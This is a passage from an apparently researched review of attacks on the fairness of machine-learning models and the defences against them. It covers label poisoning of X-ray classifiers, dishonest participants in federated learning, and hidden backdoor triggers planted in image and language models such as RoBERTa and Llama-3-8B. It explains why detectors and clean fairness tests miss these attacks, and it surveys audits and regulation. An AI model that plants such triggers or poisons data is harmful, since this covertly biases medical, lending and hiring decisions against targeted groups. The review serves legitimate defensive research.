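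Relabelling 75% of the women's pneumonia cases made the network miss significantly more women with pneumonia, but neither its overall performance nor its AUC for women changed significantly. This suggests that the network gave women lower scores in general, which AUC doesn't detect. A hospital that monitored only AUC could have missed the problem even if it had checked women separately.

Comparing a group with the average can also hide the damage. Before the attack, the network missed a smaller share of pneumonia cases among patients under 20 than among patients overall. With half of this group's cases relabelled, its miss rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate, and with 75% relabelled it was 5 points above. Neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing a group with its own earlier results would be a more sensitive check.

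The bias carried over to about 420,000 X-rays from Stanford and Boston that the network had not been trained on. It also spread to similar patients. For example, relabelling cases among people aged 60 to 80 made the network miss more cases among those aged 40 to 60. Two other network designs gave broadly similar results, although whether men or women were more vulnerable depended on the design.

Kulkarni and colleagues overstate their case when they call such attacks undetectable. They altered the labels in the validation set, which developers use to monitor training, so a hospital that relied on that set would have had no warning. But doctors could find false labels by rereading some of the X-rays. Suppose 20% of the women have pneumonia and an attacker relabels three quarters of them as healthy. About 16% of the women labelled healthy would be ill, and a doctor who reread 50 of their X-rays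 would expect to find about eight with pneumonia.

The researchers did not test a fairness algorithm, and it is hard to guess how one would have performed. Reweighing would increase the influence of the women whose pneumonia labels were still correct, which might undo some of the damage. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the extra weight went largely to the attacker's own records. A fairness algorithm may help or harm depending on whether the attacker removes examples from a small subgroup or adds them.

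### What a defender can check

A fairness check on the training data is of little use after poisoning, because those data include the attacker's records. The gap of 0.37 appeared only on clean test records. The small set of verified records that Konstantinov and Lampert suggest would be enough to reveal a gap this large, because with 50 people from each group who truly have the outcome, the standard error of the difference between the groups' true positive rates is at most 0.10.

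Subgroup sizes and label rates can also reveal tampering. If most of the added COMPAS records came from the smallest subgroup, its share of the data would have risen from 7% to as much as 16%. The attack on the X-ray labels would have cut the recorded rate of pneumonia among women by three quarters. A defender who knows the normal figures would notice either change, but a developer downloading the dataset for the first time has nothing to compare it with.

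Anomaly filters seem less promising. One such filter failed to catch the false records that Mehrabi and colleagues added, and an attacker who only selects from genuine people's records adds nothing false for a filter to find. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of a related attack on labels, in which two defences that search for suspicious training examples failed and a newer one, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success. A filter that deletes unusual records from a small subgroup can also harm the people it should protect, because some of those records will belong to genuine members of a minority.

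Another option is to loosen the fairness requirement, which reduced the damage in both studies of equalized odds. But this also widens the gap when nobody attacks, from 0.06 to 0.11 in Chang and colleagues' experiment. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a company that buys data from unknown sources but not for a hospital that controls its own records.

### One dishonest participant in joint training

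Hospitals and banks often can't pool their records, for legal or commercial reasons. Federated learning lets them train a model together without doing so. A central server sends the current model to every participant, each trains it on its own records, and the server combines the resulting changes, called updates:

new model = old model + Σ (participant's share of all records × participant's update)

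The server never receives the records, which protects privacy but makes it difficult to tell whether an update came from honest training.

In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten participants training a small neural network. One or two of them were dishonest and sent updates meant to bias the model while keeping it accurate. The researchers compared seven methods of combining updates, most of which try to limit the influence of unusual or unfair updates. The table shows the demographic parity gap on the Adult data for five of these methods.

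| How the server combines updates | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Median of the updates | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| Krum (keeps a single typical update) | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |

FairFed weights each participant by how its local fairness compares with the overall fairness. It was designed for participants with different kinds of data, but the researchers divided the records at random, so the honest participants had nearly identical data and FairFed did no better than plain averaging. With one attacker, the gap under FairFed rose from 0.368 to 0.442.

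FairTrade did much better. Each participant trains under a fairness constraint, and the method searches for a compromise between fairness and accuracy. One attacker raised the gap from 0.020 to 0.049, and two raised it to 0.084. That is four times the original gap but still far smaller than the gap under any other method, even when the other methods were not attacked.

Here the fairness-trained model stayed fairer than the ordinary one, which looks like the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the attackers controlled different things. Chang and colleagues' attacker added records to the data on which the model had to be fair. Under FairTrade, the nine honest participants applied the constraint to their own untouched records, and the attacker could only influence the combined model. Kasyap and colleagues also used the same general attack against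 every method, so an attack designed specifically for FairTrade might do more damage.

FairTrade's advantage varied between datasets. On records of credit-card customers, the closest of the five datasets to a lending decision, two attackers raised FairTrade's gap from 0.005 to 0.090 and raised plain averaging's gap from 0.108 to 0.201. On data about law students, one attacker raised FairTrade's gap to 0.046 and plain averaging's to 0.042, so FairTrade offered no protection there.

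The effects were much larger when participants held records of different kinds of people, as hospitals in different towns would. In this setting, two attackers raised the gap on Adult from 0.314 to 0.986 under plain averaging, close to the maximum of 1, but only from 0.045 to 0.085 under FairTrade. Accuracy also fell, to about 50% under plain averaging and from 75% to 58% under FairTrade, and an honest participant would surely notice such large drops.

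The paper reports that the attack increased bias by up to 90%, but that figure refers to a gap that rose from 0.001 to 0.010 under FairTrade on another census dataset. This was a tenfold increase, and the final gap was still tiny. The networks also seem weak. About 75% of people in the Adult data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate, while these networks scored between 67% and 73%. Unless the paper defines accuracy differently, its results may not apply to a model anyone would want to use.

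A single attacker could probably do less harm in a larger network. One attacker among ten equal participants has a tenth of the influence, but would have only a fiftieth in a network of 50 hospitals.

### Limiting the attacker's influence

Standard defences against poisoning discard or give less weight to updates that differ from the rest. They gave some protection here, as one attacker widened the gap on Adult by 0.02 when the server took the median of the updates, compared with 0.07 under plain averaging. But the gap was still about 0.4, because these defences don't try to remove bias that was present before the attack.

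Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, designed a defence specifically for attacks on fairness, with groups of banks in mind. Each participant reports F, its local gap in equal opportunity, along with its update. The server then calculates

weight = (η − F) / (sum of η − F over all participants)

where η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose two banks report gaps of 0.22, an attacker reports 0.85, and η is 1.01. The attacker's weight is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.79 + 0.79), or about 0.09, instead of the 0.33 it would have if all three counted equally.

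Trivedi and colleagues proved that, under their method, a participant's weight always falls as its reported gap rises but never reaches zero, so no participant's customers are left out of the training entirely. FairFed offers neither guarantee. In the researchers' tests, it excluded one participant entirely on Taiwan Credit, a lending dataset. An attacker can also keep a high weight under FairFed by matching the average level of unfairness. The server can further limit the damage by capping the size of every update, so that no attacker can move the model by more than its weight times the cap.

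On Taiwan Credit, the defence reduced the attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a rule that ignored fairness and the amount of data each participant had. The attacker in that test kept its accuracy within four percentage points of an honest participant's, so a defence based only on accuracy would not have detected it.

The defence assumes that participants report their gaps honestly, which an attacker is unlikely to do. If the attacker in the example reported a gap of 0 instead of 0.85, its weight would be 1.01 / (1.01 + 0.79 + 0.79), or 0.39, which is more than the one-third it would have under equal weighting. Trivedi and colleagues state this assumption and treat forged reports as outside the scope of their defence. To rule out forged reports, the server would need proof that each participant had calculated its gap correctly.

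The defence also does little if the honest participants' models are already unfair. If two honest banks report gaps of 0.50 and the attacker reports 0.60, the attacker's weight only falls from 0.33 to 0.29. Even a large cut in weight doesn't guarantee a fairer model for the honest participants. In tests without an attacker, no method was consistently best. Trivedi and colleagues did not compare their defence with FairTrade, which they call the most important missing experiment. On the published evidence, a bank has more reason to try FairTrade first.

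In *GuardFed* (2025), the server uses a small set of clean records to judge how each update affects accuracy and fairness, instead of relying on participants' own reports. This is a more plausible defence against participants willing to lie, but it requires somebody to give the server real records, which federated learning was meant to avoid. Those records must also include enough people from small groups, or the server's estimate of each update's fairness will be mostly noise.

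Defences can also cause unfairness, a problem that Rance and Svoboda (2025) raise about robust training. A hospital that serves mainly one minority may send unusual updates because its patients differ from those elsewhere. A server that discards outliers would then remove information that the shared model needs to work well for those patients. In Kasyap and colleagues' experiments, the effect was small. When participants held data on different kinds of people and nobody attacked, the gap was 0.314 under plain averaging and between 0.328 and 0.339 under the four standard defences. The effect could be larger in a real network where only one or two hospitals treat most of a minority's patients. Before adopting such a defence, the hospitals should compare each group's error rates with and without it.

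## Experiments that tamper with inputs or plant hidden triggers

An attacker may be able to alter a finished model's inputs, such as a photograph of a mole, without access to the training data. An attacker with that access may plant a hidden trigger and use it later. Researchers have tested fairness-trained networks against altered inputs since 2022, but the main experiments with hidden triggers used ordinary networks.

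### Why a fair network can be easier to fool

An adversarial perturbation pushes a case across the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a model puts in different categories. When the model gives a single score, the boundary is the threshold. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue that fairness training tends to move the boundary closer to the average case, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the model's decision.

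Their proof uses one measurement and two equally common classes. Suppose the measurement averages −1 in the first class, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of K. The threshold that gives both classes the same error rate is then

t = −1 + 2 / (K + 1)

The table works this out for K = 3.

| | Most accurate threshold | Equal-error threshold |
|---|---|---|
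| Position | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Errors in the first class | 7% | 31% |
| Errors in the second class | 43% | 31% |
| Cases that a push of 0.2 turns from right to wrong | 2.8% | 4.9% |

If the classes are equally common and have equal error rates, the model assigns half of all cases to each class. The threshold is therefore the median, and no other point has a smaller average distance to the cases.

In the published version, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), the team tested the idea on deep networks by adding a penalty for differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. As they raised the penalty, the gaps between groups shrank, but the average distance to the decision boundary fell sharply and the networks made more mistakes even on unaltered images. The attack turned correct answers into wrong ones up to 9% more often in the fair networks than in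 ordinary ones.

This may not apply well to a bank or hospital, because the proof treats the class being predicted as the protected group. So do the experiments on two of the three image collections, which show clothes, animals and vehicles. In the third, the networks predicted people's ethnicity or age from their faces, and the same trait seems to have defined the groups. A lender's groups each contain both good and bad borrowers, so equal error rates don't put the threshold at the median. In the loan example, lowering group B's threshold could move it to a score that many applicants have or to one that few have.

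As a remedy, Tran and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with a "ramp loss", which never exceeds 1. The usual loss grows without limit as a misclassified case gets further from the boundary, so a few badly misclassified cases in one group can move the boundary a long way. Fair networks trained with the ramp loss made fewer errors, with and without an attack.

### An attack aimed at the gap

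Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, studied an attacker who tries to widen the gap between groups instead of causing as many errors as possible. The attack raises scores in the group that already does better and lowers them in the other. In one test, a network predicted people's sex using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs and their attributes. Changing its inputs by at most 0.1 widened the gap in true positive rates between young and old people from 0.03 to 0.86.

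They also attacked neural networks trained with three fairness algorithms, one for each stage at which such algorithms can act. The gap rose sharply in these networks too, so being fairer before the attack gave them no real protection. This work came eight months before *TrojFair*, and one of its four datasets was German Credit. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler than the networks that hospitals use for images.

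Their defence combines a fairness algorithm with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that have already been altered to cause mistakes. To see why this might help against an attack on fairness, suppose the attacker can change every input by up to α. The score then moves, up or down, by roughly

α × (sum of the absolute slopes of the score with respect to each input)

Adversarial training tends to flatten these slopes, which limits how far scores move in either direction. Both directions matter because the two attacks often push the same score opposite ways. In the loan example, an attack on accuracy lowers the scores of good borrowers and raises those of defaulters. An attack on fairness raises everyone's score in group A and lowers everyone's in group B. The two attacks move scores in the same direction only for group A's 40 defaulters and group B's 40 good borrowers.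 For the other 120 applicants, Chai and Wang derive limits on the damage by comparing them with similar people in the other group. These limits are loose if the two groups have few similar members.

The table shows the equalized-odds gap for networks using the version of the defence that corrects the training labels first. Here the gap is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, so its maximum is 2.

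| Data | No attack | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| German Credit | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| COMPAS | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.71 |

The defence clearly helped on CelebA, where it cut the gap in true positive rates under changes of 0.1 from 0.86 to 0.14. It helped much less on German Credit, the only lending data, and failed against larger changes on COMPAS. The result on Adult makes the defence look better than it is, because the defended network recognised only about 27% of White high earners even before the attack, and a model that predicts a low income for nearly everyone can't treat groups very differently.

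The attack is also less realistic for tables than for images. Many entries in a loan file, such as whether the applicant owns a home, are categories usually coded as 0 or 1, so an attacker can't change them by a small amount like 0.1. The attacker must also know everyone's group and alter files in both groups. Someone who controlled a hospital's image server could perhaps do that, but a single loan applicant could not.

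### Whether fairness and robustness conflict

In the later conference paper, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025), Chai, Jang and colleagues argue that resistance to attacks on fairness and resistance to attacks on accuracy strengthen each other. They add in a plain-language summary that methods for keeping a model accurate under attack need only minor adjustments to keep it fair as well. This seems to be the opposite of what Tran and colleagues found.

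The two results are mostly compatible because Tran and colleagues studied how adding a fairness requirement affects a network's resistance, while Chai and colleagues studied whether a network trained to resist one kind of attack also resists the other. A fairness penalty could bring the boundary closer to people while adversarial training flattens the slopes, and both teams would be right. They also agree that fairness training alone doesn't make a network safe.

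Two studies seem to disagree about how well fairness training and adversarial training combine. When Tran and colleagues trained networks for both, stronger adversarial training reduced errors under attack at every level of the fairness penalty, but it significantly increased errors on ordinary images. They conclude that accuracy, fairness and robustness are hard to achieve together. Chai and Wang report that adding a fairness algorithm to adversarial training improved resistance further. However, Chai and Wang mainly measured the gap between groups, whereas Tran and colleagues measured errors under attack, so the experiments don't resolve the disagreement.

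Adversarial training can also create unfairness. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) found in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* that training against larger perturbations widened the gaps between classes in accuracy under attack. The classes were the categories being predicted, not groups of people, so this is only indirect evidence about fairness.

### Altered training photographs

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, added slightly altered photographs with correct labels to the training data. This is data poisoning without a trigger. The changes are meant to be invisible, as in an adversarial perturbation, so a person checking the dataset would see nothing wrong. The attacker in these experiments knew everything about the network but did not know the test images.

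The researchers trained the networks on samples balanced to be fair to men and women. This is a simple fairness algorithm, so the networks were fairness-trained in a weak sense. One network judged whether a face was attractive, a label that is a matter of opinion. Altering 5% of the training data raised its equalized-odds gap, again out of 2, from 0.04 to 0.39. A second version of the attack apparently did more damage, but the paper gives the gap as 0.33 in its text and 1.02 in its table.

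For comparison, they ran Chang and colleagues' attack, which was designed for simple classifiers and selects real records to add. It raised the same network's gap to only 0.09. Attacks that work on a dozen columns of numbers may therefore be much weaker against a deep network, although this network had no explicit fairness constraint for the attack to exploit.

The defence, robust-fair training, has two opposing steps. One alters the training photographs to make the network as unfair as possible, and the other trains the network on the altered photographs, giving every group equal weight. Against twice as many altered photographs, the defence cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.25, which is still about six times the original gap. For a network that detected smiles, the gap barely changed, from 0.14 to 0.13. For one that judged age in a second collection of faces, the gap fell from 0.70 to 0.32, but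 accuracy also fell by three percentage points.

### Hidden triggers in skin images and text

*TrojFair*, by Zheng and colleagues, describes an attacker who gets access to part of a medical dataset, perhaps by deceiving staff, and alters some of the images. The attacker never sees the network that someone else later trains on the data. Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on 16,577 skin photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, 33,126 from ISIC and 108,501 faces from FairFace. The table shows results for one network design, ResNet-18. The last two columns show the share of people for whom the network gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present.

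| Collection and targeted group | Accuracy gap, no trigger | Accuracy gap, with trigger | Targeted group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, women | 1.0 points | 49.6 points | 97.1% | 22.1% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark-skinned patients | 4.5 points | 57.6 points | 93.6% | 12.4% |
| ISIC, patients under 20 | 13.7 points | 65.7 points | 88.9% | 4.3% |

In Fitzpatrick17k, the attacker's chosen answer was "malignant", so dark-skinned patients with harmless moles could face needless biopsies. Across all the collections and network designs, the attack succeeded on at least 88.77% of the targeted group. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.44 percentage points on average, and by 1.1 points in the worst case. On the faces, the attacker had altered 15% of the training data, a large share. When the attacker altered 1%, the gap under the trigger was still 29 points, but the attack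 was less selective and also affected 41% of men.

Zheng and colleagues call these ordinary networks fair because their accuracy on clean images differed little between groups, but on ISIC the gap was 13 points before any attack. A fairness test would have flagged this network, but the auditor would probably have blamed ordinary bias in the data. Equal accuracy is also a weak standard, because a model that misclassified 10% of one group by missing cancers and 10% of another by raising false alarms would have no accuracy gap.

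*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) extended the attack to text, using the language models RoBERTa, XLNet and Llama-3-8B. One task was to recognise abusive comments, and the attacker wanted abuse about Jewish topics to pass as harmless. With the trigger present, RoBERTa gave the attacker's answer for 91% of comments in the targeted group and 22% of the others. Its accuracy on clean comments fell only from 89.3% to 88.4%. Across all tasks and models, the attack succeeded on 78% to 96% of the targeted group. None of the tasks came from medicine, lending or hiring, and the paper describes no fairness algorithm in its main experiments.

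### A trigger that survives further training

In the most recent attack, described in *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026), the attacker publishes a tampered pre-trained model that answers questions about images, and a hospital downloads it and continues training it on its own patients' data. The trigger could survive this training because the hospital's images wouldn't normally contain it, which is also why the yellow squares survived in Salman and colleagues' experiments.

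Luo and Shu tested the attack on skin images and chest X-rays, among other data, with sex as the protected trait. They retrained each tampered model twice on new clean images. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women on skin images that contained the trigger.

| Attack | At release | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu | 49 points | 28–33 points | 28–33 points |
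| *TrojFair* | 64 points | 14–21 points | 9–10 points |
| *BadFair* | 56 points | 8–13 points | 6–7 points |

The ranges cover three methods of updating the model. Further training removed most of the effect of the two older attacks but much less of the effect of the new one. After two updates with the most common method, the model was correct for about 93% of men and 62% of women when the trigger was present. On skin images without the trigger, it was about 96% accurate, and the gap between men and women was at most 1.5 points.

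The X-ray results are weaker evidence. The gap under the trigger was still 14 to 15 points after two updates, but the model was only about 56% accurate on clean images, so a hospital would have little reason to use it. Luo and Shu also assume that the attacker can predict what kind of data the hospital will use. Their description of the models and training mentions no fairness algorithm.

### What a fairness test on clean data can miss

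None of these hidden-trigger experiments shows whether a fairness algorithm would have helped. It may not have, because a network that has learned the attacker's false labels makes almost no errors on its training data, so a fairness penalty would have little to correct, as with the X-rays that Cherepanova and colleagues' networks memorised. Retraining the last layer on a small set of verified images might work better, but that needs testing.

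A fairness test on clean data can't rule out a hidden trigger, however many cases it includes. The overall gap, if both parts disadvantage the same group, is

(1 − q) × gap without the trigger + q × gap with the trigger

where q is the share of inputs that contain the trigger. In a clean test set, q is zero, so the second part disappears whatever its size. Monitoring the model in use may not help much either. If one in every 1,000 skin images contained the trigger, the gap in the Fitzpatrick17k experiment would rise from 4.53 to about 4.58 points, which nobody would notice.

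Programs that look for hidden triggers directly have done badly so far. Xue and colleagues tested two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, on 50 tampered models and 50 clean ones. PICCOLO detected six of the tampered models and DBS detected nine, although both had detected at least 45 of 50 models with ordinary triggers that affect every group. They raised only one or two false alarms, so a warning from either would be worth taking seriously, but the absence of a warning would be very weak evidence that a model is clean.

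Both teams then adapted a detector to search each group separately, which assumes the defender knows which trait the attacker has chosen. For images, the adapted detector flagged 21 of 30 tampered networks but also 19 of 30 clean ones, hardly better than guessing. For text, it classified 14 of 20 models correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the improvement may not be real.

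Defences that try to repair the model have had partial success. In Luo and Shu's tests, fine-pruning, which removes part of the network, reduced the gap under the trigger from 14.6 to 5.7 points after two updates. Spectral signatures, a method that filters out suspicious training examples, left a gap of 16.1 points. Luo and Shu note that a fairness audit would typically flag a gap of 5.7 points. But the audit would have to include the trigger, and an auditor doesn't know what it looks like.

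Replay, in which a developer mixes older examples into each update so that the model doesn't forget them, seemed to make the problem worse. Luo and Shu suggest that it preserves the attacker's association along with everything else. It is plausible that replay has this effect, but its size is unclear because the gaps they report for the other update methods in this comparison are about twice those in their main results.

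### Whether fairness training reveals who was in the data

An attacker may want to learn about the training data instead of changing the model's decisions. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Models often give more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. If a model's confidence averages 0.95 for patients in its training data and 0.80 for others, an attacker can guess that anyone above 0.90 was included. If the model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis.

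In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri, who also worked on the COMPAS poisoning experiments, found that fairness constraints made such attacks more successful against disadvantaged groups. The increase was larger when the training data were more biased. The attacks probably work better because the extra influence that made small groups useful to a poisoner also leads the model to memorise their members' data.

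Tian and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025). They tested methods that act during training and found that fairer classifiers generally resisted standard membership attacks better than ordinary ones, because the methods lowered the model's confidence about most of its training examples. However, an attacker who could query both the original model and its fairer replacement did better than the standard attacks by comparing the two models' outputs.

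Both findings can be true, because fairness training could make most people harder to identify while exposing members of a small group. An average over everyone would hide that. A hospital that replaces a biased model with a fairer one should therefore measure the risk separately for each group and withdraw the old model so that nobody can compare the two.

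## Whether deployed systems are tested for tampering

The attacks in the last two sections all took place in laboratories. Many hospitals and some employers check their deployed models for bias, and a growing number of organisations check their AI tools for security weaknesses. But surveys and regulators mostly treat these checks separately, and there is little public evidence that anyone routinely tests whether a deployed model stays fair when someone tampers with it.

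### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from NYC DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

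An independent auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects in each racial group, each sex and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share who score above the median. The audit reports each group's "impact ratio", the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a claim under other discrimination laws. The audits don't cover age or disability, two of the traits at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

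The law doesn't require auditors to look for tampering, but they could detect some attacks by accident. Most audits use records of real candidates, so poisoning that made a tool reject more women would lower the ratio for women, although the auditor would have no particular reason to suspect an attack. A hidden trigger in a handful of applications would barely change the ratio. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which could hide an attack on one of them. If ten similar employers each had a ratio of 0.90 and an attack lowered one employer's ratio to 0.50, the pooled ratio would fall only to 0.86.

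Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no tool that it covers.

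The tools in published audits may also look fairer than other tools. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit could be rational, because Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and publishing a low ratio could help someone win a larger discrimination claim.

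Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, since each audit reports many ratios and one low one is enough. A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some candidates. If a tool selected s of the n candidates known to belong to a group, and x more candidates are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

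s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black candidates and half of the White candidates, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.90. If another 50 candidates did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. These extremes assume that all 50 were Black, which is unlikely. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown candidates were split among groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

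About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of real candidates' records, and some auditors had generated the scores with a random-number function. Random scores provide no information about the tool, including whether anyone has tampered with it. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or what evidence they collect. An auditor who receives only a table of past decisions can't test the model on altered applications. A company may also be able to mislead its auditor, for instance by choosing which data to provide.

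In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department, which may be one reason it received so few complaints. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, but these concern complaints, notices and published audits, so even full enforcement would not involve checking for tampering.

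### What hospitals and other organisations check

Hospitals report much more bias testing than New York's employers have published. In 2024, 74% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested at least a few of them for bias on their own data, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) by ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology. The share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, but was 31% among independent hospitals. Of all respondents, 21% did not know whether their hospital tested for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a quick comparison of two groups would count the same as a thorough study.

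The survey covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch, but not tampering. IT staff had some responsibility for evaluating models at 41% of hospitals, the lowest share of any group listed. If nobody with security training sees the results, a hospital is likely to attribute a new gap between patient groups to ordinary bias rather than tampering.

Many hospitals also can't inspect how their models were trained. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of these, 73% got it entirely from sources other than the company that supplies their patient records system, such as outside vendors. A hospital that buys a finished network can test it on its own patients, but it usually can't check the training images for false labels.

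Organisations in general have become more careful about security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Comissoneru, Swann and Xia, 2020) reported on interviews with 28 organisations, most of which were not equipped to protect their models or to detect an attack. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. But this survey covers every kind of AI tool and every kind of weakness, including leaks of confidential data through chatbots, so it can't show how many organisations test for poisoned training data or for its effect on different groups.

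*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns altered inputs, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and the theft of their models. It also cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act will require checks for both bias and vulnerability to tampering. Its high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and much of the AI in medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent or reduce them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned training data,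 tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Article 15 doesn't mention fairness between groups. But according to the Act's preamble, a lack of robustness could lead to "biased outputs", so a regulator might read Articles 10 and 15 together. Otherwise a developer could satisfy Article 10 with clean data and Article 15 by showing that the model stays accurate under attack. A model could pass a test of overall accuracy after it had become unfair, as in the X-ray experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

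Colorado dropped its main testing duties before they took effect. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. It also offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation through adversarial testing, which would have given them a reason to attack their own models. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also removes the impact assessments, but companies must still disclose their use of automated decisions and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge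 by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

Other states have favoured disclosure over testing. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about automated tools, but it does not require bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois bans the use of AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, and specifically prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers there have good reason to test for bias, but the same account mentions no duty to test for tampering.

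In *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care*, the American Hospital Association lists American rules and standards for clinical AI, including testing of medical devices before sale, transparency requirements for patient records software, a ban on discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds, and voluntary cybersecurity standards. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a voluntary certification in responsible AI. HIT Consultant reports that it covers bias reduction and safety monitoring.

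The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has come closest to connecting fairness with security. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in medical devices recommends that manufacturers report how well a device works for different groups of patients. The draft's discussion of cybersecurity also warns that attackers could manipulate training data to introduce or worsen bias, or plant a backdoor that triggers biased behaviour later. *TrojFair* described this threat. However, FDA guidance isn't binding, and the draft doesn't set out a test for such tampering.

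Banks have formally checked their models for longer than most hospitals or employers. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance telling banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened and monitor it in use. The guidance attributed risk mainly to model errors and misuse, and left fairness to lending law. A bank that followed it might notice that poisoning had made a model less accurate but miss the damage to its fairness.

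The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, is a voluntary reference that gives developers a shared vocabulary for attacks. For predictive models, it groups attacks by whether they aim to make a system unusable, cause wrong outputs or extract private information. It does not list unfairness as a separate goal, but it does discuss poisoning aimed at one part of the population, which could produce a fairness gap. It also notes that making a model more robust can make it less fair.

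| Rule or guidance | Fairness | Tampering | Fairness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Examine data for bias and reduce it | Resist poisoning and altered inputs | Not expressly covered |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Results for groups of patients | Assess threats to data and models | Named as a threat |
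| US bank guidance, 2011 | Left to lending law | Not a focus | Not covered |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Discussed as a trade-off | Classifies attacks | Covered only indirectly |

### Looking for a real attack

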